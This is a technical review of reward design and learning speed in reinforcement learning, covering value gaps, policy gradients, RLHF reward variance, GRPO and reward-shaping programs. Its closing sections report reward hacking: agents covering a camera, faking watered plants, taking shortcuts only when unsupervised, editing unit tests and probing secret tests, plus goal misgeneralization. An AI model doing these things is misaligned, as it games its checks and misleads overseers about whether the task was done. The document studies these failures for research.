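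*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) shows how churn can compound in agents with separate value and policy networks. An unintended change in the value estimates alters the direction of the policy update, and the altered policy then changes the targets for the next round of value estimates. Adding a penalty for changing the networks' outputs on states outside the current batch reduced churn and improved learning in several families of tasks.

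Churn occurs within one training run, but small gaps also make separate runs produce different policies. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this in an eight-step chain of decisions with tiny gaps. In 500 runs, a planner that always took the action with the highest estimated value produced 168 different policies. Raising the planner's tolerance for near-ties from 0 to 0.03 cut the number to 12.

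Hussing and colleagues use temperature for the same purpose. They prove that two runs have similar policies if the temperature is high enough relative to the disagreement between their value estimates. Since one run has no access to another's estimates, their algorithm instead uses the disagreement between two value networks within a run. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude and the variance in returns by around half.

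Neither a tie-breaking rule nor a temperature makes the runs agree on Alice's policy. If the tolerance for near-ties is larger than the gap, the tie-breaking rule determines the action, which may be the unacceptable one every time. If the temperature is 0.1 in TWO ROUTES, the runs agree with one another, but they all take route B about half the time, which is not what Alice wants.

### Policy gradients

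Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, Bob keeps a score for each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(score). After each reward, he raises the score of the action he took and lowers the others, by amounts proportional to the reward and to a learning rate η. (If the reward is negative, the changes go the other way.) With two actions, let p be the probability of the better one and Δ the difference in average reward. The better action's lead in score then grows on average by

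2η × p(1 − p) × Δ

per attempt. Progress is slow when Δ is small, and also when p is close to 0, because Bob then hardly ever tries the better action.

If we ignore random fluctuations, raising p from 50 to 95 percent takes about 12.4/(ηΔ) attempts. In TWO ROUTES, Δ is 0.01 before discounting, so a learning rate of η = 0.01 requires about 124,000 episodes. After an alarm in ALARM, Δ is 2 and the rewards can be noiseless, so Bob can use a higher learning rate. At η = 0.1, he needs 62 alarms, or about 12,400 episodes.

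A higher learning rate would speed up TWO ROUTES too, but noise limits how high it can go. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient. With two actions, a learning rate just below the gap gives nearly optimal regret. The number of attempts then grows as 1/Δ², as it does for other methods.

With many actions, the learning rate may have to be much smaller, on the order of Δ². Lattimore considers one best action, one that is worse by a small Δ, and many obviously bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it. Whichever of the two gets lucky early is chosen more often, so its score rises faster and its lead grows. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of the two, effectively chosen at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad actions have disappeared.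 If it is the slightly worse action, Bob may keep taking it for a very long time.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, extends the positive result to ordinary, step-by-step learning. A sufficient condition on the learning rate is

η ≤ Δ² / (120 × largest gap × log(nk))

for k actions and n attempts. With ten actions, a million attempts and gaps between 0.01 and 1, this is about 0.00000005. The regret bound is proportional to 1/η, so in this example it exceeds the total reward at stake and guarantees nothing. The constant 120 is an artefact of the proof, but the continuous-time example suggests that the dependence on Δ² is real.

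By contrast, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that this kind of policy gradient eventually converges to the best action at any constant learning rate. The two results are compatible because the proof doesn't limit how long convergence can take. In Lattimore's example, the time Bob can be stuck grows exponentially with the number of bad actions.

### Rewards that barely separate a language model's outputs

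In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. They then use policy gradients to train a language model to produce outputs that score higher. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. A reward with a tiny gap can rank every pair correctly, just as Alice's reward can rank every policy correctly.

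*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that an accurate reward model does not guarantee fast training. The paper also examines reward variance, the variance of the reward across the outputs that the language model currently produces for a prompt. If two outputs are possible, their rewards differ by Δ, and the better one has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)Δ². The variance is low if the rewards are close together or if the model almost always gives the same output.

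They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Shrinking every reward difference tenfold divides the variance by 100, so this minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6. The actual slowdown can be greater, as in the two-action calculation above, where it is tenfold at a fixed learning rate. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof also shows that the gradient cannot quickly become large again. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. Training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if that model gives a much higher reward to a single good output.

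Their main experiment used the language model Pythia-2.8B and treated the scores of a strong reward model as the true preferences. They trained five imperfect reward models on these preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the language model with each.

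The squeezed reward had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the imperfect reward models. Those models ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly, but the true score rose significantly faster with them than with the squeezed reward. Across the rewards tested, the rise in the true score after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance alone and 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where the true score can stop rising or fall if the language model exploits errors in an imperfect reward.

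The experiment suggests that Alice can't judge well how quickly Bob will learn the ranking just by checking it. Reward variance also depends on the language model, so the same reward can work well for one model and badly for another. If the model rarely produces an acceptable output at first, even a large gap produces little variance, much as Bob learns little from an alarm that rarely sounds.

A penalty for departing from the starting model makes low reward variance more damaging. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models on multi-turn tasks and sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task grew with the variance, but the gradient from the penalty and an entropy bonus was about the same in every group, so it dominated where the variance was lowest. They link this to a failure they call template collapse, in which the model's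 reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the problem.

Training only on the prompts with the highest variance at each step improved performance across planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. Alice should use this filter with care, because if her most important decision has a tiny gap and noiseless rewards, its prompts have low variance and the filter may remove them from training.

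### Does dividing by the spread rescue a small gap?

GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method for language models, has a step that seems made for small gaps. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each one, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that output's probability. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give the formula:

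advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight outputs earn the same reward and the eighth earns more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the difference in reward is 1 or 0.001. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the effect fades once the difference is smaller than that constant.

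If the rewards are exact, dividing by their spread makes up for a small gap. Suppose Bob earns a fixed 0.01 for one output and 0 for another. After the division, a group containing both produces the same update as if the rewards were 1 and 0, which also makes it easier to overcome the penalty for departing from the starting model. But the group has to contain both outputs. If all the rewards are equal, their spread is zero and the group provides no signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes. Adding artificial failures to a group of successes creates a signal, and adding more gives the successes a larger advantage. However, the same paper reports that larger advantages do not lead to better performance.

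In TWO ROUTES, dividing by the spread within a group leaves the difference of 0.01 as hard to detect as before. Each episode earns 1 or −1, so the spread is about 1 and comes almost entirely from luck. In groups of two with one attempt at each route, when exactly one attempt succeeds, it is the one on route A 50.5 percent of the time. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. Nearly half of the updates from groups with exactly one success therefore push Bob towards route B, as strongly as the rest push him towards route A.

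The division does harm when the rewards are close together and the scoring is noisy. Suppose output A's true reward is 0.01 higher than output B's, and the scorer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. In a group with one A and one B, B gets the higher score 47 percent of the time. The updates for this prompt, whether right or wrong, would be small without the division, but the division makes them as large as those for a prompt where one output is better by a full point.

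*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes this problem in recommender systems, where rewards are estimated from a limited number of people's responses. If the differences within a group are no larger than the estimation error, chance determines the sign of the advantages, but their size stays the same. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch instead gives such groups little weight, but also gives little weight to groups with small, real differences, so the designer has to know which kind is more common.

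The experimental evidence fits this account. Li and colleagues trained models on conversation prompts using a reward model's scores, which are noisy and often close together. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the outputs. Removing it made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics problems. The division has an advantage when rewards are reliable. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), it reduces the variance of the gradient and makes training more stable, though the variant Dr. GRPO omits it.

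Dividing by the spread can also change the training objective. If an output is either right or wrong and the model is right with probability p, ordinary training maximizes the average of p over all prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reviews the result that, with the division and large groups, training instead maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p). The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small improvement at p = 0.01 counts about five times as much as the same improvement at p = 0.5. The best policy for a single prompt stays the same, but the best compromise can change when a model has to trade success on one prompt against success on another.

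The change can be larger if an output's reward depends on the rest of its group, for example through a bonus for diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a case where training settles on a mixture of two answers. With groups of four, theory predicts that one answer has probability 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. In a nine-billion-parameter model trained with the division, the probability was 0.695.

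## Can a designer widen the gap, and does learning improve?

For a fixed environment, acceptable set and reward range, the bounded linear program already finds the widest start-state gap that any permitted reward can produce. Alice can still maximize a different margin, or change what the rewards depend on, what the state records or which policies she accepts. A wider gap helps Bob learn when rewards are noisy, but in the experiments so far, other properties of the reward explain much of the improvement in learning, and in one comparison all of it.

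### Three margins to maximize

Abel and colleagues' program maximizes the smallest start-state margin. Ng and Russell's program uses action gaps instead. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* first describes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and then needs a way to choose one of them. In the form that Komanduru and Honorio give, the program maximizes

Σ (value of the desired action − value of the next best action) − λ · Σ |R(s)|

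where both sums run over all states and no difference may be negative. The second term is a sparsity penalty. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) maximize the smallest action gap across all states because they want rewards that a learner can learn from quickly.

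If rewards may depend on actions, all three objectives lead to the same rewards in ALARM, 1 for stopping and −1 for continuing. But the start-state gap is 0.0095, which suggests that these rewards barely express the task, while the action gap is 2, which suggests the opposite. Ng and Russell's objective is 2 − 2λ when λ is below 1. When λ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the gap, so the program returns zero reward everywhere, which makes both policies optimal.

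Sowerby and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state, as Ng and Russell do in their initial results. Both responses to the alarm end the episode, so such rewards cannot distinguish them, and all three margins are zero.

The objectives can also lead to different rewards. Suppose ALARM also has a decision in the start state, where a machine can run or stand idle and the designer wants it to run. In either case, the alarm then goes off with probability 0.005. After an alarm, the machine can run or make an emergency stop, and the designer wants it to stop. The reward can depend only on the machine's action, so running earns the same amount x before and after an alarm.

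The best reward is −1 for standing idle and 1 for an emergency stop. The reward for running, x, has to be a compromise, because raising it widens the action gap at the start, which is 1 + x, but narrows the gap after an alarm, which is 1 − x.

| Objective | Reward for running | Action gap at the start | Action gap after an alarm | Start-state gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest start-state margin | −0.99 | 0.0095 | 1.99 | 0.0095 |
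| Smallest action gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00475 |
| Summed action gaps, λ between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00475 |

The action gaps sum to 2 whatever the reward x for running, so without the sparsity penalty, Ng and Russell's program could return any x from −1 to 1. At x = 1, running would tie with an emergency stop.

Maximizing the start-state gap doubles it, from 0.00475 to 0.0095, but only by making the everyday choice between starting actions almost a tie. If each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1, Bob needs about 60,000 trials of each starting action under this design to be 95 percent sure which is better, or 121,000 episodes in total. With a reward of 0 for running, he needs six trials of each starting action and six of each response to the alarm. Testing the responses requires twelve alarms, which take 2,400 episodes on average, so Bob learns about fifty times faster with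 the reward that has the narrower start-state gap.

The wider start-state gap still helps if Alice relies on a guarantee about value. A policy whose value is within 0.007 of optimal must be the acceptable one under the first reward in the table, but it could be unacceptable under the other two.

### Setting the margin in advance

In policy teaching, the designer instead fixes the margin and looks for the smallest change to an existing reward that achieves it. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the margin can always be achieved in their setting, where every policy visits every state and rewards are unbounded.

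One way to do it is to leave the rewards for the target policy's own actions alone and lower the others. Take the policy that deviates from the target only by choosing action a in state s. The reward for a in s has to fall by

(value of the deviating policy − value of the target + required margin) / (visits of the deviating policy to s)

or stay the same if this number is negative. Each deviating policy uses only one rejected action, so the designer can calculate every reduction separately. The target's value stays the same throughout.

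This may change the rewards more than necessary. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the smallest possible change, measured by its largest single entry, is at least α/2 times the largest of these reductions. α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs, so the bound is most informative when actions have similar effects.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a convex program for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The program tests whether any reward of limited size can give a target policy a positive margin while leaving the rewards for that policy's own actions unchanged.

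### What rescaling and shaping can do

Multiplying every reward by 100 widens the gap, but the range of the rewards and the noise from the outcomes grow with it, so Bob needs as many trials as before.

Rescaling helps only against disturbances of a fixed size. Suppose a faulty sensor in TWO ROUTES adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward. This doubles the variance, so Bob needs about 216,000 episodes instead of 108,000. Multiplying the designed rewards by 10 lowers this to about 109,000. Further scaling can save only about another thousand episodes, because it also scales up the random variation in the outcomes.

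Potential-based shaping, which produced reward Q in the ring of ten cells, also preserves the ranking of policies. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may make a different policy optimal.

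Shaping shifts every policy's start-state value by the same amount, and it shifts the values of all actions in a given state by the same amount, so it changes neither the start-state gap nor the action gaps.

Shaping can, however, change the range of the rewards. Suppose an agent receives 1 at a goal and nothing on the way, with γ = 0.95. Adding a potential of 1 in every state, including the goal, changes the rewards to −0.05 per step and 0 at the goal. The rewards now span 0.05 instead of 1, so the designer can multiply them by 20 and stay within the limits. This gives a penalty of 1 per step and makes the gap twenty times as wide. Shaping and rescaling can therefore help a designer who wrote the original reward by hand, but not one who used the bounded program, because it already searched all shaped and rescaled rewards within the limits.

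A learner can also benefit from shaping when the gap stays the same. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets the original rewards but adds the potentials to its initial value estimates. A good potential therefore has the same effect as starting with better estimates. If the potential of each state is its optimal value, the action with the highest immediate shaped reward is optimal, so the learner doesn't have to look ahead.

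Shaping can even remove noise from the rewards. In TWO ROUTES, suppose success has a potential of 1, failure −1 and the start 0. If the designer calculates each route's expected potential in advance and uses it as the reward for choosing that route, route A gives 0.0095, route B gives 0, and the outcomes give no further reward. The gap is still 0.0095, but the rewards are no longer random, so Bob needs two episodes instead of 108,000.

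But the designer has then done the work Bob was meant to do, because the calculation uses the designer's estimate of the success probabilities. If that estimate ranks the routes wrongly, Bob will learn the wrong route. If the added reward instead depends on the outcome Bob actually reaches, it is as noisy as before.

### Making the gap visible sooner

A fully shaped reward usually has a different value in almost every state, which makes it hard to read and check. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) proposes a compromise called explicable reward design, in which only a limited number of states besides the goal states may carry a reward.

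The method treats the original action gaps as a minimum. In each state, the target policy's action must beat every action that was not optimal under the original reward by at least the smallest such margin under that reward. Among the rewards that meet this condition, the method searches for one whose gap appears within a few steps. It calculates how far ahead the target policy's action would be if the agent counted only the rewards of those steps, and penalizes any shortfall from the original gap. The experiments use horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps.

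Devidze proves that shaping with the optimal values has no shortfall at any horizon, so it gets the best possible score. To find a sparser reward, the algorithm adds one rewarded state at a time, always choosing the state that improves the score most.

One experiment used a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. The agent received a reward of 10 for leaving through the goal, and each action it chose had a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a different one. It learned by Q-learning, and Devidze averaged the results over 40 runs. A handmade reward, which gave 1 for optimal actions and −1 for others in five chosen states, led to suboptimal behaviour. The optimized reward fixed this with the same five states. The agent did about as well when the reward used only three states, which the algorithm chose.

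In the other experiment, the agent moved along a line and had to pick up a key before going to the goal. It could not learn this task under the original reward. Both the fully shaped reward and an optimized one with five rewarded regions substantially improved learning. Since the method does not try to widen the original gaps, these results suggest that the timing of rewards can matter as much as the size of the gap.

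### Changing the task itself

If the gap is still too small, Alice can relax the restrictions that keep it small, for example by rewarding the choice of route in TWO ROUTES as well as the outcome.

Adding information to the state can create a gap where none existed. In the XOR task, Bob must use each action exactly once. If the second state also records his first action, Alice can give a reward of 1 for switching actions and −1 for repeating, with equal rewards for both first actions. Every acceptable policy is then worth 0.95 and every unacceptable one −0.95, so the gap is 1.9.

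The drawback is that the environment becomes larger. Bob has to learn the right response separately for each version of the second state, and he practices only one version per episode. He must also be able to observe the added information, and Abel and colleagues point out that Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive.

Extra information doesn't help in ALARM, where the gap is small because alarms are rare. Alice could run drills instead. If the alarm goes off in half of the training episodes, the gap rises to 0.95, and stopping still ranks first.

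Alice can also revise the acceptable set. Suppose she doesn't mind how the machine in the example responds to an alarm. She can then give a reward of 1 for both running and an emergency stop, which widens the start-state gap from 0.0095 to 2. This is sensible if ignoring the alarm would do little harm, but not if the alarm protects a town, because the machine's response is now left to chance.

Sometimes it is better to induce a permitted policy other than the best-performing one. In one of Banihashem and colleagues' simulations, an agent can go to a goal worth 10 or one worth 5, but Alice forbids it to head for a third goal worth 50. They score each solution by the size of the reward change plus the performance the agent gives up, so lower is better. Inducing the best-performing permitted policy scored 14.96. Their search selected the goal worth 5 instead, which needed a much smaller reward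 change and scored 3.82. In all three of their environments, a larger margin required a larger reward change.

Alice may not need to list policies at all. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) starts from states to reach and states to avoid. A policy is better if it reaches the good states sooner and more reliably, and stays out of the bad ones for longer. Some policies do better on one of these counts and worse on another, so the method accepts any policy that no other policy beats overall. Its rewards guarantee such a policy in every environment, and they led to fast learning with several algorithms, including ones that use neural networks. But a designer who needs one particular policy cannot rely on this guarantee.

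### What happened when agents learned from constructed rewards

Abel and colleagues tested one of their constructed rewards in a four-by-three grid with a wall, a flag and a fire. Moves slip sideways 35 percent of the time. The researchers chose two acceptable policies, both very cautious. Next to the fire, both policies point the agent in a safe direction, and it moves forward when it slips.

For comparison, Abel and colleagues used the usual reward of 1 for reaching the flag and −1 for entering the fire. Under each reward, they trained a Q-learning agent 50 times, for 250 episodes of ten steps each time, with a learning rate of 0.1 and random actions 20 percent of the time. After every episode, they took the policy that was best by the agent's current estimates and counted how many changes separated it from the nearest acceptable policy in the states it would pass through.

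The agent quickly matched an acceptable policy when it learned from the constructed reward, but fell slightly short of a perfect match with the usual reward. Even an agent that learned the usual reward perfectly would fall short, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal. The experiment shows that Q-learning can find Alice's policies from a constructed reward, but not whether a wider gap helps, because it does not compare rewards with different gaps for the same task.

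Sowerby and colleagues made that kind of comparison on a similar grid, with lava instead of fire and a 20 percent chance of slipping. They drew about 10 million random reward functions with values between −1 and 1 in each state. Only about 5,000 of them, or 0.05 percent, made the target policy optimal. They ran Q-learning on each of these for 10,000 steps and counted how often the agent's highest-valued action matched the target policy's. The counts differed greatly, although these rewards all had the same optimal policy.

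One proposed explanation for the differences is how far ahead each reward requires an agent to plan. A reward's subjective discount is the smallest discount factor for which the target policy is optimal at every value from there up to the environment's own discount factor. A low value means even a short-sighted agent would choose the right actions. Agents reliably learned faster with rewards that had a low subjective discount.

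Their linear program can therefore require the margin at two discount factors, the real one and a lower one. The lowest subjective discount among the random rewards was about 0.55, and the program reduced this to practically zero. The resulting reward gave −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 at the goal and −1 in the lava. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the correct action 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 times under the grid's standard reward of −0.04, 1 and −1.

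Planning less far ahead adds constraints, which can only reduce the largest achievable action gap. Sowerby and colleagues had to require a gap of at least 0.01 to keep it from shrinking to zero. When they varied the lower discount factor, learning was fastest at an intermediate value, not with the widest gap or the shortest horizon. They suspect that an intermediate horizon acts as a form of regularization, but they did not test this.

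They also used a chain of 60 states, in which the agent starts at the left end and has to walk to a goal at the right end. With γ = 0.95, they compared three rewards:

| Reward | Smallest action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0485 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0509 |

The smallest gap is at the left end, 59 steps from the goal, where a wrong move wastes one step. Under the goal reward, the extra step delays reaching the goal, which reduces the reward's discounted value of 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485 by 5 percent. Under the step penalty, the extra step adds one more penalty at the end of the walk, discounted to 0.0485. The combined reward has both effects, so its gap is the sum of the other two.

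The agent learned about equally fast with the step penalty and the combined reward, and more slowly with the goal reward. The wider gaps cannot explain this difference. The step penalty is the goal reward after the shaping and rescaling described above, so a policy worth v under the goal reward is worth 20v − 20 under the step penalty. A Q-learning agent that starts with estimates of zero under the step penalty makes exactly the same choices as one that starts with estimates of 1 under the goal reward.

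No policy in the chain is worth more than 1 under the goal reward, so these initial estimates are optimistic. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, which leads it to try others. An agent that gets the goal reward and starts from zero wanders at random until it reaches the goal. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which found that the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, but only quadratically with step penalties. The combined reward corresponds to initial estimates of about 0.95, which explains why it performed much like the step penalty. Because the chain has no noise, multiplying the gap by 20 has no effect by itself.

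Adding subgoals gave stronger evidence that the gap matters. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state and gave it a reward of −0.7, with −1 in the ordinary states and 1 at the goal. The agent learned more slowly than with the combined reward and no subgoals. Before the goal, walking on earns an average of −0.9 per step, while stepping back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour earns −0.85. Walking on is better only because of the distant goal, and the action gap at the first subgoal is about 0.004, less than a tenth of the gap without subgoals. When the linear program was used to set the subgoal rewards, they increased towards the goal, and the agent learned much faster than with constant subgoal rewards.

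In the last comparison, every state had its own reward. The linear program's reward function had a subjective discount of only 0.21. Its rewards were negative everywhere before the goal, so the agent had no reason to linger. Sowerby and colleagues also tried a reward function of this kind with an action gap close to zero. The agent learned much worse from it, even though both functions made the same policy optimal. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a tiny gap can slow learning, although the two functions may also have differed in how far ahead the agent had to look.

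## What can go wrong when the gap is wide?

When the start-state gap is wide, every unacceptable policy earns much less than the acceptable ones in the designer's model. But the reward may still favour the wrong action in states that the acceptable policies never reach, and the real environment may allow actions that the model leaves out. A neural network can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. More data of the same kind does not fix any of these problems.

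### Six assumptions

Abel and colleagues list the assumptions behind their results:

1. Reward functions are deterministic and Markov.
2. The policies of interest are deterministic.
3. The environment has finitely many states and actions. (Alice must also know its transition probabilities.)
4. The discount factor is a fixed part of the environment.
5. The effect of the reward on the learning process does not count.
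6. The start-state value determines whether a reward realizes a task.

They call relaxing these assumptions a critical direction for future work. According to Abel and Ho, Bowling and colleagues later relaxed some of them, allowing environments that the agent only partly observes, policies that depend on the whole history, and a discount that varies between experiences. But their theorem still concerns which preferences a reward can represent, not what an agent learns from it.

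### States off the intended path

The sixth assumption can cause trouble even for a perfect learner. Suppose a delivery robot starts outside a customer's house. It can deliver its parcel, which ends the episode, or cross the road. On the far side it can stop and wait for staff, which also ends the episode, or cross back to where it started. Alice wants it to deliver the parcel. If it ends up on the far side, she wants it to stop there, because a robot in the road endangers traffic.

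A robot that delivers at once never reaches the far side, so Alice has to accept both policies that begin by delivering, or the algorithm will return "none exists". If she accepts both, the bounded program finds a gap of 2.95. This gap requires rewards of 1 for delivering, −1 for crossing and −1 for stopping. Delivering is then worth 1, and crossing followed by stopping is worth −1 − 0.95 = −1.95. The reward for driving back can be anything from −1 to about 0.85.

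Now a passer-by carries the robot across the road. Stopping there earns −1. Driving back earns at least −1 and lets the robot deliver its parcel one step later, so it is worth at least −1 + 0.95 = −0.05. Under every reward with the widest gap, the robot's best choice is therefore to drive back through the traffic. The program penalizes stopping because the penalty lowers the value of a policy that crosses the road and then stops. None of its constraints compares stopping with driving back for a robot that is already on the far side.

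Alice can avoid this by rewarding the action she approves of in every state, including states she never expects the robot to reach. If delivering and stopping earn 1 and the other two actions earn −1, stopping on the far side is worth 1.05 more than driving back. The start-state gap falls from 2.95 to 1.05, so the reward with the narrower gap is safer here.

She could also add the disturbance to the model. If the robot starts on the far side in 1 percent of episodes, she can accept only the policy that stops there, but the gap can then be at most about 0.02. The original gap was so wide partly because the task didn't include this decision.

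Even with a better reward, the robot needs practice on the far side, and it gets none if it delivers its parcel in every episode.

### Actions and facts missing from the model

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward from a camera at each step, 1 if the floor looks clean and −1 if it looks dirty. In Alice's model, the floor starts dirty, cleaning makes it clean by the next step, and a clean floor becomes dirty again half the time. Always cleaning a dirty floor is worth 5.8 and never cleaning is worth −20, so the gap is 25.8.

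The real robot can also cover the lens, and a covered camera always shows a clean floor. Covering the lens at the start gives a reward of −1 for the first step and 1 for every step after that. The total is 18, which is 12.2 more than the robot gets by cleaning.

The gap gives no protection here because none of the program's constraints include covering the lens. The value of the acceptable policy is a better guide to the risk. With rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20, so if cleaning earned 20, an action that Alice forgot could at most tie with it. Cleaning earns only 5.8, so a forgotten action could earn much more.

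*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines this kind of problem formally. A simulator state is a blind spot if it represents at least one real state in which the agent's learned action is unacceptable. In the cleaning example, "the floor looks clean" represents both a clean floor and a dirty floor behind a covered lens, and leaving the floor alone is acceptable only if it is clean. The paper's method uses a limited amount of feedback to predict which states are blind spots, so that the agent can ask a person for help in them.

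The designer may also forget something the agent will encounter. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward with dirt, grass and a target in mind and forgets that lava might exist. The reward function still gives lava some value, because lava has measurable features such as colour, but that value is arbitrary. Maximizing the reward will probably lead the agent into lava.

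A general penalty for side effects may not help. These penalties often measure how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that the agent's state may include only the features relevant to its task. If the state doesn't record vases, the penalty won't count a broken vase as a change.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in an environment much like the camera example. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can instead make them all look watered. Its observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, and a hidden score depends on whether they are really watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.0 on both. The prompts didn't explain the task or the reward, so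 GPT-5-mini's result doesn't show that it was trying to cheat.

They also trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a grid with a forbidden shortcut. The observed reward penalizes the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalizes it. The supervisor is part of the state here, so the missing piece is a penalty in the reward. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of only about 25, though its run stopped before it had fully converged. In tests on the smaller models, neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor finer credit for individual steps led to the safe route.

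Large models also find missing actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that the safety organization Redwood Research trained on coding tasks. The reward depended on unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program, and both models learned to edit the test files. The paper also cites an evaluation by the testing organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests.

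A model may exploit the reward function even if it can solve the task properly. In a controlled coding environment, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models capable of the intended mathematical reasoning switched during training to exploits that took less effort. A small proportion of bad examples in earlier training made this much more likely. On identical tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found substantially more exploits from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, than from the related model DeepSeek-V3.

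### Learning a different goal

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is correct and the model omits nothing. In the best-known early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

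When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the training reward. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

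The reward was also right in the new levels, since it gave 10 for reaching the coin wherever the coin was. But "go to the coin" and "go to the right" produce the same behaviour in every training level, so they have the same visitation vector there and no reward can separate them. Both beat policies that run into enemies by the same wide gap.

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of a level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

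How common such levels have to be depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a small maze. With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training mazes. In another version, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and separating the two in about 1 percent of the mazes was enough. Training for much longer made the mouse only slightly more reliable in the dish version.

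Their theory explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes, ignoring the cheese in those mazes lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The gap for this mistake is tiny, even though it is wide for most others. By the near-optimality rule, a learner guaranteed only to come within 0.01 of optimal may ignore the cheese in all of those mazes.

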